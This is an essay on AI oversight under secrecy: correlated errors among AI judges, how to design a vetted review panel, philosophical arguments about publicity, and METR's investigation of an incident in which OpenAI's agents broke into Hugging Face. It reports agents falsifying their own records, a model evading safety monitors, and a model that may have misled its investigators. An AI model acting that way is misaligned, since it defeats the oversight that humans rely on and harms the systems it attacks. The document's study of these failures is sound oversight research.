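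A panel's diversity doesn't help outsiders if the panel publishes only a single view. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons, which judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with that judgement and proved to be right. The public version, issued the same month, left out the bureau's dissent, so readers could not tell that the specialists were divided. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks AI companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ, which would reveal this kind of split. Publishing a count of votes and a general reason for each dissent would rarely help an attacker.

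### Do AI overseers add diversity?

AI models are a cheap way to fill out a small panel and can work inside the developer's own computers, but different models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the diversity they add. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

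In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that allows for chance. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. Two models that match on 91 per cent score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy.

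Kohli applied the effective-number formula to nine AI judges from seven companies. On the main test, they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so a panel of similar judges, however large, could not be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones. Picking only the best judge from each company gave slightly worse results, because the best judges failed on the same hard questions.

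Other recent tests also found that different models make similar errors. In a study of 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading what the models took to be true. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all of the confident mistakes made by a different kind of AI judge. Most of these tests used models weaker than the best of late 2026, but newer models may share more errors if errors grow more alike with capability.

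Asking a model to disagree with people does not do much to make its errors differ from theirs. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes attempts to do this in forecasting by telling a model to reason as a contrarian, correct for human mistakes or use different information. In all but one case, the model's errors still tended to go in the same direction as the human ones.

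People and models are less likely to make the same mistakes than two models are. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 416 people and several models nearly 4,000 questions of the kind overseers face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. The correlation in errors was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. Small groups of people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and the main model 65.3 per cent. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

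Nobody knows how to achieve that. The methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the human and AI answers did no better on average than the better of the two alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had found a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from a simple combination. Showing people a model's suggestions also made them less useful as a check. On questions the model got wrong, human groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time without help and only 20.6 per cent after seeing the model's three best answers. Specialists might resist bad suggestions better than these participants, who were online workers, but overseers should still record their own judgement before they look at the AI's, because doing so is easy.

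AI auditors are still useful as searchers, because a person can check what they report. But when a panel counts opinions, it should treat all its AI auditors together as one or two members, however many it runs.

### Ten people for the 60 pages

The panel for the hypothetical report has to judge whether the developer can safely keep using its model internally, and to look for dangers the developer missed. All ten members read the summary on pages 1 to 5 and the safety argument on pages 52 to 60. Each also reads other pages:

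| Member | Also reads | Mistake the member is there to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who finds software flaws for a living | 6–35 | Attacks that would work more widely than the developer thinks |
| Maintainer of widely used free software | 6–35 | Repairs that will take longer than planned |
| University researcher who studies reasoning traces | 36–43 | Reasoning written to mislead whoever reads it |
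| Specialist in attacking AI monitors | 36–51 | Ways past the monitors that page 55 does not mention |
| Investigator of fraud by bank staff | 44–51 | Employees who could help a thief |
| Government AI tester | 6–43 | Results that look odd beside those of other developers |
| Statistician from medical research | 6–20 | Conclusions that rest on too few trials |
| Aviation safety engineer | 44–51 | Small failures that become serious in combination |
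| Critic who thinks the developer understates the danger | All but the attack code | Excessive trust in the developer |
| Critic who thinks such dangers are usually exaggerated | All but the attack code | Excessive alarm, and remedies that cost too much |

An outside body should choose each member by lot from several qualified candidates. The developer may object to someone for stated security reasons, but may not choose the replacement. No two members should have the same main funder, and no more than three should come from the AI safety community. Suppose a panel of ten includes three members from that community, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.1. The average correlation is then 0.11, and the panel is equivalent to 5.0 independent people. If all ten came from the same community and every pair had a correlation of 0.3, the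 panel would be equivalent to 2.7.

Those correlations are guesses, but the outside body could check them roughly by giving candidates systems with planted flaws, as researchers already do when they test AI auditors, and recording which flaws each person misses. Kohli needed about 200 questions for a stable estimate of how independent the AI judges were, far more than a busy specialist could answer about hard problems. But 20 would be enough to identify two candidates who miss almost exactly the same flaws, and the panel needs only one of them.

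Working alone, each member writes down how likely the conclusion on page 5 is to be right and what might be wrong with it, and only then sees what the AI auditors have found. The members next work in two teams, one on the model's abilities and one on the safeguards, with a critic in each. When the teams meet, every member first reports anything only they have read. Any one member can have a concern checked, and nobody drops a promising attack on the monitors until three people have tried it.

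At the end the panel votes, and the developer publishes the vote count with a short reason from each dissenter. If the statistician thinks the developer ran too few trials to estimate how often the monitors fail, the public can read that objection without learning how the model got past the monitors.

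## Can a safety claim be properly tested when the public cannot see the evidence?

A carefully chosen panel of ten can still leave out the one person who would have spotted the flaw in the developer's safety argument. According to an old argument in philosophy, leaving anyone out always matters, because nobody should be confident in a claim until everyone has had a chance to criticise it. If that is right, vetted overseers can improve a safety claim but can't finish testing it.

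Anthropic's approach assumes that evaluators can test a safety claim even when the public can't see all the evidence. Since the company can't publish everything, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. It aims for evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Even if it succeeds, the public will still know less than the evaluators.

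### The critic nobody thought to invite

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because people are fallible, no one can justify silencing an opinion by assuming it is false. The opinion may be wholly or partly true. Even if it is false, people who never hear it forget the reasons for their own view. Mill concluded that our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

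Mill discussed a form of restricted access. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books so that they could rebut them, while lay people needed special permission that was hard to get. Mill thought this gave the clergy a better education than the laity but no more freedom, since neither group could choose what to believe. Vetted overseers have more freedom than those clergy, provided they may reach any conclusion and say so.

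Mill, however, was defending the freedom to argue, and did not claim that anyone has to publish dangerous facts. The argument for access also depends on the premise that people who can't see the evidence have few specifics to challenge, even if they are free to object.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper held that scientific statements are objective because different people can test them. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he imagined Robinson Crusoe building a laboratory on his island and writing papers that happened to match real science. Popper denied that this would be science, because nobody else could check Crusoe's results or correct his prejudices.

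Popper required that anyone who learned the technique could repeat an experiment, though he did not expect everyone to repeat every one. People can learn a technique without permission from whoever made the claim, but a vetted overseer needs permission to see the evidence, so somebody has to decide in advance whose criticism is worth hearing.

The argument for openness depends on the premise that nobody knows in advance who holds the decisive objection. If so, even a fair and skilful selection of critics cannot fully replace openness, because a body that picks a panel to cover different kinds of mistake can cover only the kinds it has thought of.

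Relying on a small panel matters more when the objection is rare. If one in ten qualified specialists would raise it, a random panel of ten has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a thousand would, the chance is 1 per cent. Such a panel will therefore miss most rare objections, and nobody can tell beforehand whether the decisive objection will be rare.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Ajeya Cotra's response to a plan for opening nearly all AI research, gives some evidence for the premise. Cotra works at METR, which had spent months on a report about the risks at several AI companies. For much of that time, only a small group of its staff could see and discuss what the companies had supplied. When the group could finally talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations" came up. Cotra doesn't list them or claim that any was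 decisive, so this evidence is only suggestive. But METR could hardly have chosen people to raise considerations it had not yet thought of.

METR also had to justify each question to the companies in advance by showing how it was relevant to the risk. This left little room to discover problems that nobody suspected. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

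Nobody knows in advance which readers will be useful critics and which will be attackers. This is a good reason to publish material that helps critics much more than attackers, but a poor reason to publish working attack code.

### Four conditions for a closed panel

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino gave a more detailed account of what criticism has to be like. She argues that evidence supports a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption rarely notice it. For example, anthropologists who thought that men's hunting had driven human evolution interpreted early chipped stones as hunting tools. Those who gave more weight to women's gathering interpreted similar stones as tools for collecting and preparing food, and the stones alone could not show who was right.

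An overseer who reads that a model skipped a safety check will see an accident if they assume that models are clumsy, and concealment if they assume that models scheme.

Longino considers a community more objective the better it meets four conditions. It needs recognised venues for criticism, and it has to change its views in response to that criticism, which Longino calls uptake. It also needs public standards that critics can appeal to, and "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means that people's views may carry different weight because of their expertise but not because of their power.

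Members of a closed panel can easily discuss criticism among themselves, but usually only the developer can let them make it public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic redact any part of it or veto it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic behaved well here, but a review that the criticised party can block is a less secure venue for criticism than a scientific journal.

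A developer may be more likely to respond to criticism from a panel than from the public. Ten people who have the developer's attention can ask for more data and get it within days, while a stranger's blog post may go unread. But outsiders can't confirm that the developer responded to the panel unless it publishes what it changed.

A panel can also apply public standards, but secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to see how close a case was. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied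 a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

The panel can't meet the condition of tempered equality, at least towards outsiders. A critic without clearance, however insightful, has no influence in a dispute about pages they may not read, and security screening tests people's trustworthiness, not their insight. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and to leave editorial control with the evaluators. This would make insiders more equal to one another and to the company, but would not help critics without clearance.

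### Evidence before certificates

In September, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) made a fuller case for publication. It concerns the risk that people will lose control of AI systems. Cotra argues that the science of this risk is too young for auditors to certify much. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove.

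In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also reported many open questions about the state of the science and about the evaluators' independence.

Cotra concludes that outside investigators should produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra calls this evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but they could interpret the evidence themselves.

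Cotra expects three benefits from publication. First, companies would learn from one another. A company can't adopt a rival's way of monitoring models without knowing it in enough detail to reproduce it, and legal and social obstacles make private exchanges between competitors very difficult. Second, publication would let scientists from outside the industry take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from going faster. Third, readers could judge the investigators, because an investigator who has to show evidence and methods can't easily hide incompetence or excessive friendliness to the company.

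These benefits require different amounts of detail. Rivals need the most, and their needs conflict directly with commercial secrecy. To judge whether an investigator was careful, a description of the sample, the method and the main doubts is often enough, and very little of that helps an attacker. When access is restricted, being able to make this judgement is also the most important benefit, because the vetted overseers are standing in for everyone else.

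Cotra admits that evidence cannot be fully transparent, because investigators have limited time and companies redact intellectual property. As a METR employee, Cotra has an interest in more outside investigations, but the proposal would also expose METR's own work to more criticism.

### What METR published about the Hugging Face incident

METR tried to work this way in August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but had agreed to let the investigators publish the scope and general terms of the investigation.

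The public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 raw extracts from the agents' reasoning traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put each paraphrase in curly brackets, so that readers can tell a model's own words from an interpretation of them, and marked the parts they were unsure of with angle brackets. In one case they were too unsure to offer a paraphrase.

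According to the report, the investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent to one another. Fifteen concerned the attack, but the investigators could find the senders of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. It then supplied a much broader set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300.

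The investigators learned from the new transcripts that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. They also learned that they had mistaken one agent's name for a stage of a project. This was uptake in Longino's sense, and all of it happened in private. The three investigators were able and had privileged access, but they still misread the evidence until they saw more of it.

A repeat of the test on the full set traced all but about one of 100 messages to an agent. The published categories add up to 101 messages, perhaps because the investigators counted one message twice. The error does not affect their conclusion, but outsiders can notice it only because the counts are public.

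Other steps are impossible to check from outside. The investigators first calculated that technical resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' activity after the agents began communicating. They thought this figure was too high and settled on 3 to 4 per cent, but their reasons for thinking so are redacted.

They also left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. It made mistakes, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Another team could address this by repeating the analysis with a different model, but not without the transcripts.

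Cotra believes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". This seems too generous, because the reader sees 30 raw extracts that the investigators chose from transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens, or pieces of words. Readers can criticize the report's reasoning, which is a real achievement, but the report does not meet Popper's requirement that others be able to repeat the test.

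The investigators and the company were also not on an equal footing. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

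When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the November study of its research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together. Outside critics are most useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but they could not see the redacted evidence.

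### Do secret institutions get worse?

Secrecy may also damage the institutions that practise it. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz of Dartmouth College defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also strengthens a country's adversaries, and asked whether, on balance, it makes a society better able to survive.

Kantrowitz thought that secrecy does damage because people in a secret project can't call on outside experts to settle a technical dispute. The side with more influence then tends to win, and leaders avoid changes of course that would embarrass them. Waste and favouritism go unnoticed, and staff carry these habits into the next secret project. In Kantrowitz's view, the damage grows with time.

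He allowed that secrecy can work well in a short emergency, when people bring the habits of open science with them. This would explain the success of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It would also mean that how well a closed AI panel worked in its first few years, when its members had recently come from open research, would be a poor guide to how well it would work in its twentieth year.

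Kantrowitz offered few examples, but the American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later wrote a history of them. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews that history. Moynihan argued that secrecy had kept the US government from assessing the Soviet Union accurately, and he discussed the CIA's perceived failure to forecast the Soviet collapse. But most academic specialists, who worked in the open, did not forecast it either, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

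Some secret agencies have lasted for decades without any clear decline, which is a good reply to Kantrowitz. The NSA, founded in 1952, knew by the mid-1970s of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers that academic researchers published only around 1990. An institution in steady decay would probably not have been some 15 years ahead of public research.

This reply is not conclusive, because outsiders hear mostly about the successes that agencies choose to reveal and cannot take a fair sample of what remains secret. In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison suggests that the secret world is so large that the open one resembles "a modest information booth" beside it.

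Kantrowitz's claim that the damage keeps growing is therefore unproven. But the case for outside criticism doesn't depend on that claim, because someone in a closed organisation who has a good technical argument but little influence has nowhere else to take it.

### Publishing the reasoning and withholding the details

A developer could publish its methods and reasoning and withhold only the details that would help an attacker. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher IBM designed in the 1970s with the NSA's help, shows the promise of this approach and one of its limits. The government published the cipher but not the reasons behind certain tables of numbers in it, because those reasons would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers.

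Critics could see that the cipher's key was short, and they warned that a machine could find it by trying every possibility. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built such a machine and found a key in less than three days. Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the unexplained tables. They were wrong, since IBM had designed the tables to resist the secret attack, but they had no way to find out because they couldn't see the reasoning behind the design.

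In that case, the reasoning itself was dangerous. The argument that an AI system is safe is seldom dangerous, so the middle course should usually work better. For example, the developer could publish the safety argument from the hypothetical 60-page report, including the fact that its monitors missed three forbidden actions in 200 trials, but withhold how the model evaded them.

An outside statistician could calculate that three misses in 200 are compatible with a true miss rate between 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. If the model tried a forbidden action 100 times a month, the chance of at least one miss in a given month would be between 26 and 99 per cent. An accident investigator might ask how the staff learned of the three misses if the monitors didn't catch them. If an employee happened to notice them, there may be others that nobody noticed. Either objection could overturn the conclusion on page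 5, and both can be raised without seeing any attack code.

Other objections can only be raised by someone who has read the withheld pages. If the developer's staff misread a reasoning trace on page 40, only a reader of that page can point out the mistake. The vetted panel could partly make up for the public's lack of access by taking questions from anyone. A member of the public might ask whether all three misses involved the same method, and the panel could check and answer yes or no. Longino would count this as a venue for criticism and, if the developer acted on the answers, as uptake.

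Attackers could also send in questions, and a long series of individually harmless answers might reveal the method. The panel would have to track what its answers revealed together and refuse some questions. It would also face the problem METR had with its questionnaire: people can ask only about what they already suspect, so an outside critic would have no chance to notice something unexpected by reading the full document.

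The developer should therefore state how far each conclusion rests on withheld evidence, much as METR's table does. A conclusion that rests mainly on withheld evidence is the judgement of the people who read that evidence. It may be a good judgement, but the developer shouldn't present it as having survived public criticism.

A developer can make its safety claims easier to test by publishing, before the trials begin, what result would count against them. If it writes its safety argument afterwards, it can usually find one that fits the results. Suppose it had announced that it would stop using the model internally if the monitors missed more than one forbidden action in 100. Anyone who later read that the monitors had missed three in 200 could see that the developer should have stopped.

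## Can power over AI be legitimate when its reasons are secret?

Suppose a developer announces in advance what result would make it stop using its model, the monitors pass, and an honest and able panel of ten correctly concludes that internal use is safe. The manager of a hospital whose software contains one of the 40 flaws might still object that a company in which she has no say has decided how much risk she should run, for reasons she is not allowed to read. She is questioning the company's legitimacy, meaning its right to hold this power and to use it as it does. Better overseers would not answer her complaint, because she is not claiming that anyone made a mistake.

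### Policies that would fail if announced

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle behind an action. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to annex a smaller neighbour. The large state can't announce its plan because other small states would unite against it, and Kant took this as a sign that the plan is unjust.

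The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that a policy that fails the test is wrong, but one that passes may also be wrong. Kant himself thought that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because announcing the threat would not weaken it. The test is therefore least useful for judging the most powerful actors. A company with a large enough lead over everyone else could likewise announce almost any policy and still carry it out.

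The result also depends on how general the stated policy is. Police can announce that they keep the dates of raids secret, even though they can't announce the date of a particular raid. Similarly, the developer could hardly announce that it was hiding the three failures on page 55 to keep customers, but it could announce that it withholds "commercially sensitive information" and then count page 55 as an example.

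The philosopher David Luban suggested a revision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses. If a policy would fail once made public, that is a sign of injustice only if the people who would make it fail have at least partly good moral grounds. This works quite well for the 60-page report. If the developer announced which 40 flaws it was helping to repair, criminals would exploit them before they were fixed, but without good grounds. Customers who left because the monitors had failed would be acting reasonably, so the need to hide the failures from them counts against the developer.

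Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by the happiness they produce, took nearly the opposite view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that secrecy could make an otherwise wrong action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A developer might similarly reason that the public would panic if it knew what the model could do, so the best policy is to hide the model and deny hiding anything. Sidgwick's argument relies on an enlightened few calculating the consequences correctly. Nobody else could check their calculations, and a developer with a financial interest in the answer is poorly suited to make them.

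### Power that nobody can contest

Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, had far less faith in an enlightened few. He believed that power corrupts those who hold it. *Transparency is Surveillance* (Nguyen, 2022) quotes him as writing that in making laws, suspicion "cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". Publicity lets citizens act as a kind of court, which Bentham called the Public Opinion Tribunal. He allowed exceptions, for instance where publicity would help an enemy, but he wanted them to be temporary. He argued that publishing a secret eventually stops being harmful, but the public will always need to judge its officials.

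Bentham's case is largely about results, since officials who expect exposure should behave better. Philip Pettit's case in *Republicanism* (1997) is about freedom from domination. On his account, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices as they please, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end tomorrow. A government can interfere in people's lives without dominating them, as long as they can contest its decisions effectively. To do that, they need reasons they can challenge, a way to bring the challenge, and a forum that will hear it fairly.

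The hospital manager has a milder version of the slave's complaint. The company could use its model to break into her systems, and little besides its good intentions and private rules prevents this. Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends much more on how likely interference is than on whether someone is able to interfere. If they are right, a secret panel that reliably makes misuse very unlikely gives her nearly everything she could ask for. In Pettit's view, the panel helps only if she has some control over it.

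Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, makes a related argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). People increasingly use secret and inscrutable computer systems to exercise power over others. Lazar argues that justifying this power requires legitimate procedures and proper authority as well as good ends. He says reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether the procedures are legitimate and the authority is proper, so the powerful owe an explanation to the whole community as well as to the individuals a decision affects.

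This kind of explanation contains much less detail than an attacker would want. The manager would need to know who decided to keep using the model, what gave them the right to make that decision, what rules they followed and what they considered. The developer could tell her all this without revealing any attack code.

### A secret with a public rule

*Democratic Secrecy*, by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (2004, first published in 1999), offers the best defence of secrecy in a democracy. As *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen 2009) summarises it, citizens can't hold leaders to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies would not work if everyone knew about them. Thompson would keep the details of such a policy secret and debate the secrecy itself in public. He argues that a secret is justified only if it promotes democratic discussion of a policy's merits,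 and if citizens and their accountable representatives can deliberate about whether it does.

Thompson called this second-order publicity. Applied to AI, it becomes second-order transparency, which means disclosing what is being withheld, who is withholding it, on what grounds, and how this affects the conclusions. The American government long fell short of this standard. Thompson reported that it created almost 10,000 new secrets a day. Until shortly before he wrote, even the rules for classifying them had been secret, so citizens could hardly have accepted those rules.

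Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) that people routinely accept policies without knowing what is in them. A law binds people because of how the legislature made it, whether or not they know or like its contents. They can therefore authorise officials to keep certain details secret, as long as the officials stay within limits that citizens have set and someone can hold them to account. The argument covers "shallow" secrets, where people know that officials are withholding something, but not "deep" secrets, whose existence officials also hide, because people can't respect a restriction they have never heard of.

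AI developers keep both shallow and deep secrets. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses in cryptography, the public knew roughly what they were withholding, so the secret was shallow. An unreleased model that a few researchers discuss by codename is a deep secret until somebody reveals that it exists.

Mokrosinska's argument is also about elected governments, and nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI. A company might reply that its secrecy already has democratic approval because legislatures have long allowed firms to keep trade secrets. That is a fair answer for a recipe or a customer list, but a weak one for a capability that puts millions of outsiders at risk, because legislatures did not have such capabilities in mind and the outsiders never chose to deal with the company.

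A company might instead argue that secrecy is necessary. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Mokrosinska denies that necessity alone gives anyone the authority to keep secrets. If a serious enough danger suspends the normal rules, each unforeseen danger becomes a reason to suspend them more easily, until they hardly limit anyone. British ministers used a veto meant for "exceptional" cases to block the release of Cabinet minutes, and the Information Commissioner similarly worried that if they vetoed most such releases, every important case would count as exceptional.

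A community may still be glad afterwards that somebody kept a secret, as defenders of the Manhattan Project's secrecy are. Mokrosinska, following the philosopher David Owen, calls this vindication, as distinct from justification, which requires reasons that people could have given in advance. A developer that hides a danger without any public rule can at best hope for vindication.

Without a clear rule, officials can also disclose selectively. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) describes how the FBI director published files from the bureau's 2016 investigation of Hillary Clinton, citing intense public interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the FBI should not also publish its files on possible crimes behind the 2008 financial crisis, which had ruined far more people. The director's principle gave no reason to treat the two cases differently. An AI developer that publishes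 whatever it thinks the public should know could likewise publish only the tests that went well.

### The rule applied to the 60 pages

For the hypothetical report, a legislature would have to debate and adopt the rule before the developer ran its tests, so that nobody could tailor it to the results. The rule would list the permitted grounds for secrecy, such as that publication would substantially help someone attack a computer system. It would also state who may use these grounds, who checks that they apply, and how long a secret may last before someone has to renew it. Each time the developer used the rule, it would publish a notice like this one:

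| What the developer is withholding | Ground | When the ground lapses | How far the conclusion on page 5 depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages 21–35, flaws and attack code | Criminals could use them at once | When most users of each program have updated | Hardly at all |
| Pages 36–43, reasoning traces | The methods work on other flaws | When open-weight models can do the same, with a first review after six months | Partly, because the traces may show whether the model tried to deceive anyone |
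| Parts of pages 44–51, monitoring rules | A thief or the model could evade the monitors | When the developer has replaced the rules | Heavily |
| Part of page 55, how the model evaded the monitors | Someone could repeat the method | When the developer has repaired the monitors | Heavily |

The hospital manager would learn from this notice that the conclusion relies heavily on material she can't read, and she could trust the conclusion less for that reason. Some evaluators' contracts already let them publish similar notices about redactions. But the evaluator and the company negotiate those contracts, so the public gets the notice without having had a say in the rules for it.

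The number of missed actions does not fit any of the grounds for secrecy in the notice. Few legislators would openly vote to let companies hide failures because the failures are embarrassing. Kant's test works better here than it did on the developer's own account of its policy, because the legislature has fixed the wording and the developer can't restate it more generally. Legislators would still have to draft the grounds carefully, because if they allowed secrecy for anything "commercially sensitive", the developer could hide the failures.

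Thompson admitted that public debate about secrecy has limits, since even a general discussion would sometimes defeat the policy. If the model had found a flaw in power station equipment that was so easy to exploit that naming the type of equipment would give it away, the developer could not publish an informative notice. Debate about a general rule is also inadequate when the controversial part of a policy is specific to one case, has irreversible effects, and would not work if people knew about it. Chinen quotes Thompson's view that the only feasible solutions are then private review by trusted representatives or debate in general terms, and that neither usually makes leaders accountable enough.

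### Who judges the secret?

Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) explains why it is hard to rely on trusted representatives. Somebody has to judge how much harm a disclosure would do, but doing this in public would disclose the information. Democracies therefore leave the judgement to the officials whose conduct is in doubt, which Sagar compares to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

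Demanding reasons from the officials may not help, because they can reply that the reasons are dangerous too. For decades, American governments refused to publish even a total budget for their intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that if a single figure were published, people would ask why it had changed, and their questions would soon lead to the details of the agency's work. Anthropic and OpenAI used similar reasoning in December when they withheld the dates of their discoveries. The reasoning is plausible in both cases, but outsiders can't check it.

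Giving the judgement to a committee creates a further problem of trust. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned of the government's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Even a fully informed committee lacks a usual safeguard. Alexander Hamilton expected that a single honest and discerning legislator could warn the public of a conspiracy, but a member of a secret committee is not allowed to do this alone. A majority could therefore protect its friends in government, or harass its rivals, without anyone outside finding out.

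Sagar accepts that secret oversight may sometimes work well, but citizens don't know when it does, so they lack a good reason to trust it. He concludes that democracies depend on leaks to catch abuses of secrecy, and therefore on the press and the character of individuals.

Seeing who sits on a committee and what rules it follows can give citizens a partial reason to trust it, even if they can't see the secrets. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* recommends including members of opposition parties, and cites Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. Citizens can then tell whether known opponents agree. The paper also describes a proposal to let a small committee pass what it learns to a second group, which gives the first a reason to behave responsibly.

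Citizens can also judge overseers by their record once secrets expire. Sagar doubts that this works well for governments, because officials decide when a secret has become harmless. Bentham himself admitted that defence and foreign affairs might need secrecy with no time limit. But an AI developer can't stop open-weight models from catching up, which takes roughly six months for hacking ability. After that, the developer has little reason to keep many of its pages secret.

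Suppose one in five of the secrets the panel approves is unjustified, and outsiders later inspect a random sample of 20 expired secrets. The chance that all 20 were justified is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If they inspected only five, it would be 33 per cent. After a few years the public could have decent evidence about whether the panel deserves trust, if the developer had kept full records. This evidence would be a poor guide to how the panel handles secrets that must be kept much longer, such as how to make a pathogen, because the panel would know that nobody was likely to check those.

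### When publicity does harm

Publicity can also do harm when the information is safe. Brian Kogelmann argues in *Secret Government* (2021) that legislators should vote by secret ballot, for the sake of political equality. The usual case for secret ballots is that nobody can reliably buy or punish a vote they can't check, and lobbyists watch legislators much more closely than most citizens do. In a review, Duke political economist Munger found the book "more likely logically correct than politically persuasive".

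The case for a secret ballot is stronger on an oversight panel, because members who hope to work with the developer again may hesitate to vote against it openly. METR's investigators felt a similar pressure when they wrote about the Hugging Face incident. Bentham favoured secret voting where publicity would expose voters to pressure from a private interest. John Stuart Mill thought voters should normally vote openly because voting is a public trust, but he too allowed secrecy where a powerful few could coerce them. The panel could vote in secret and publish the count, and an outside body could publish each member's votes a few years after that member leaves.

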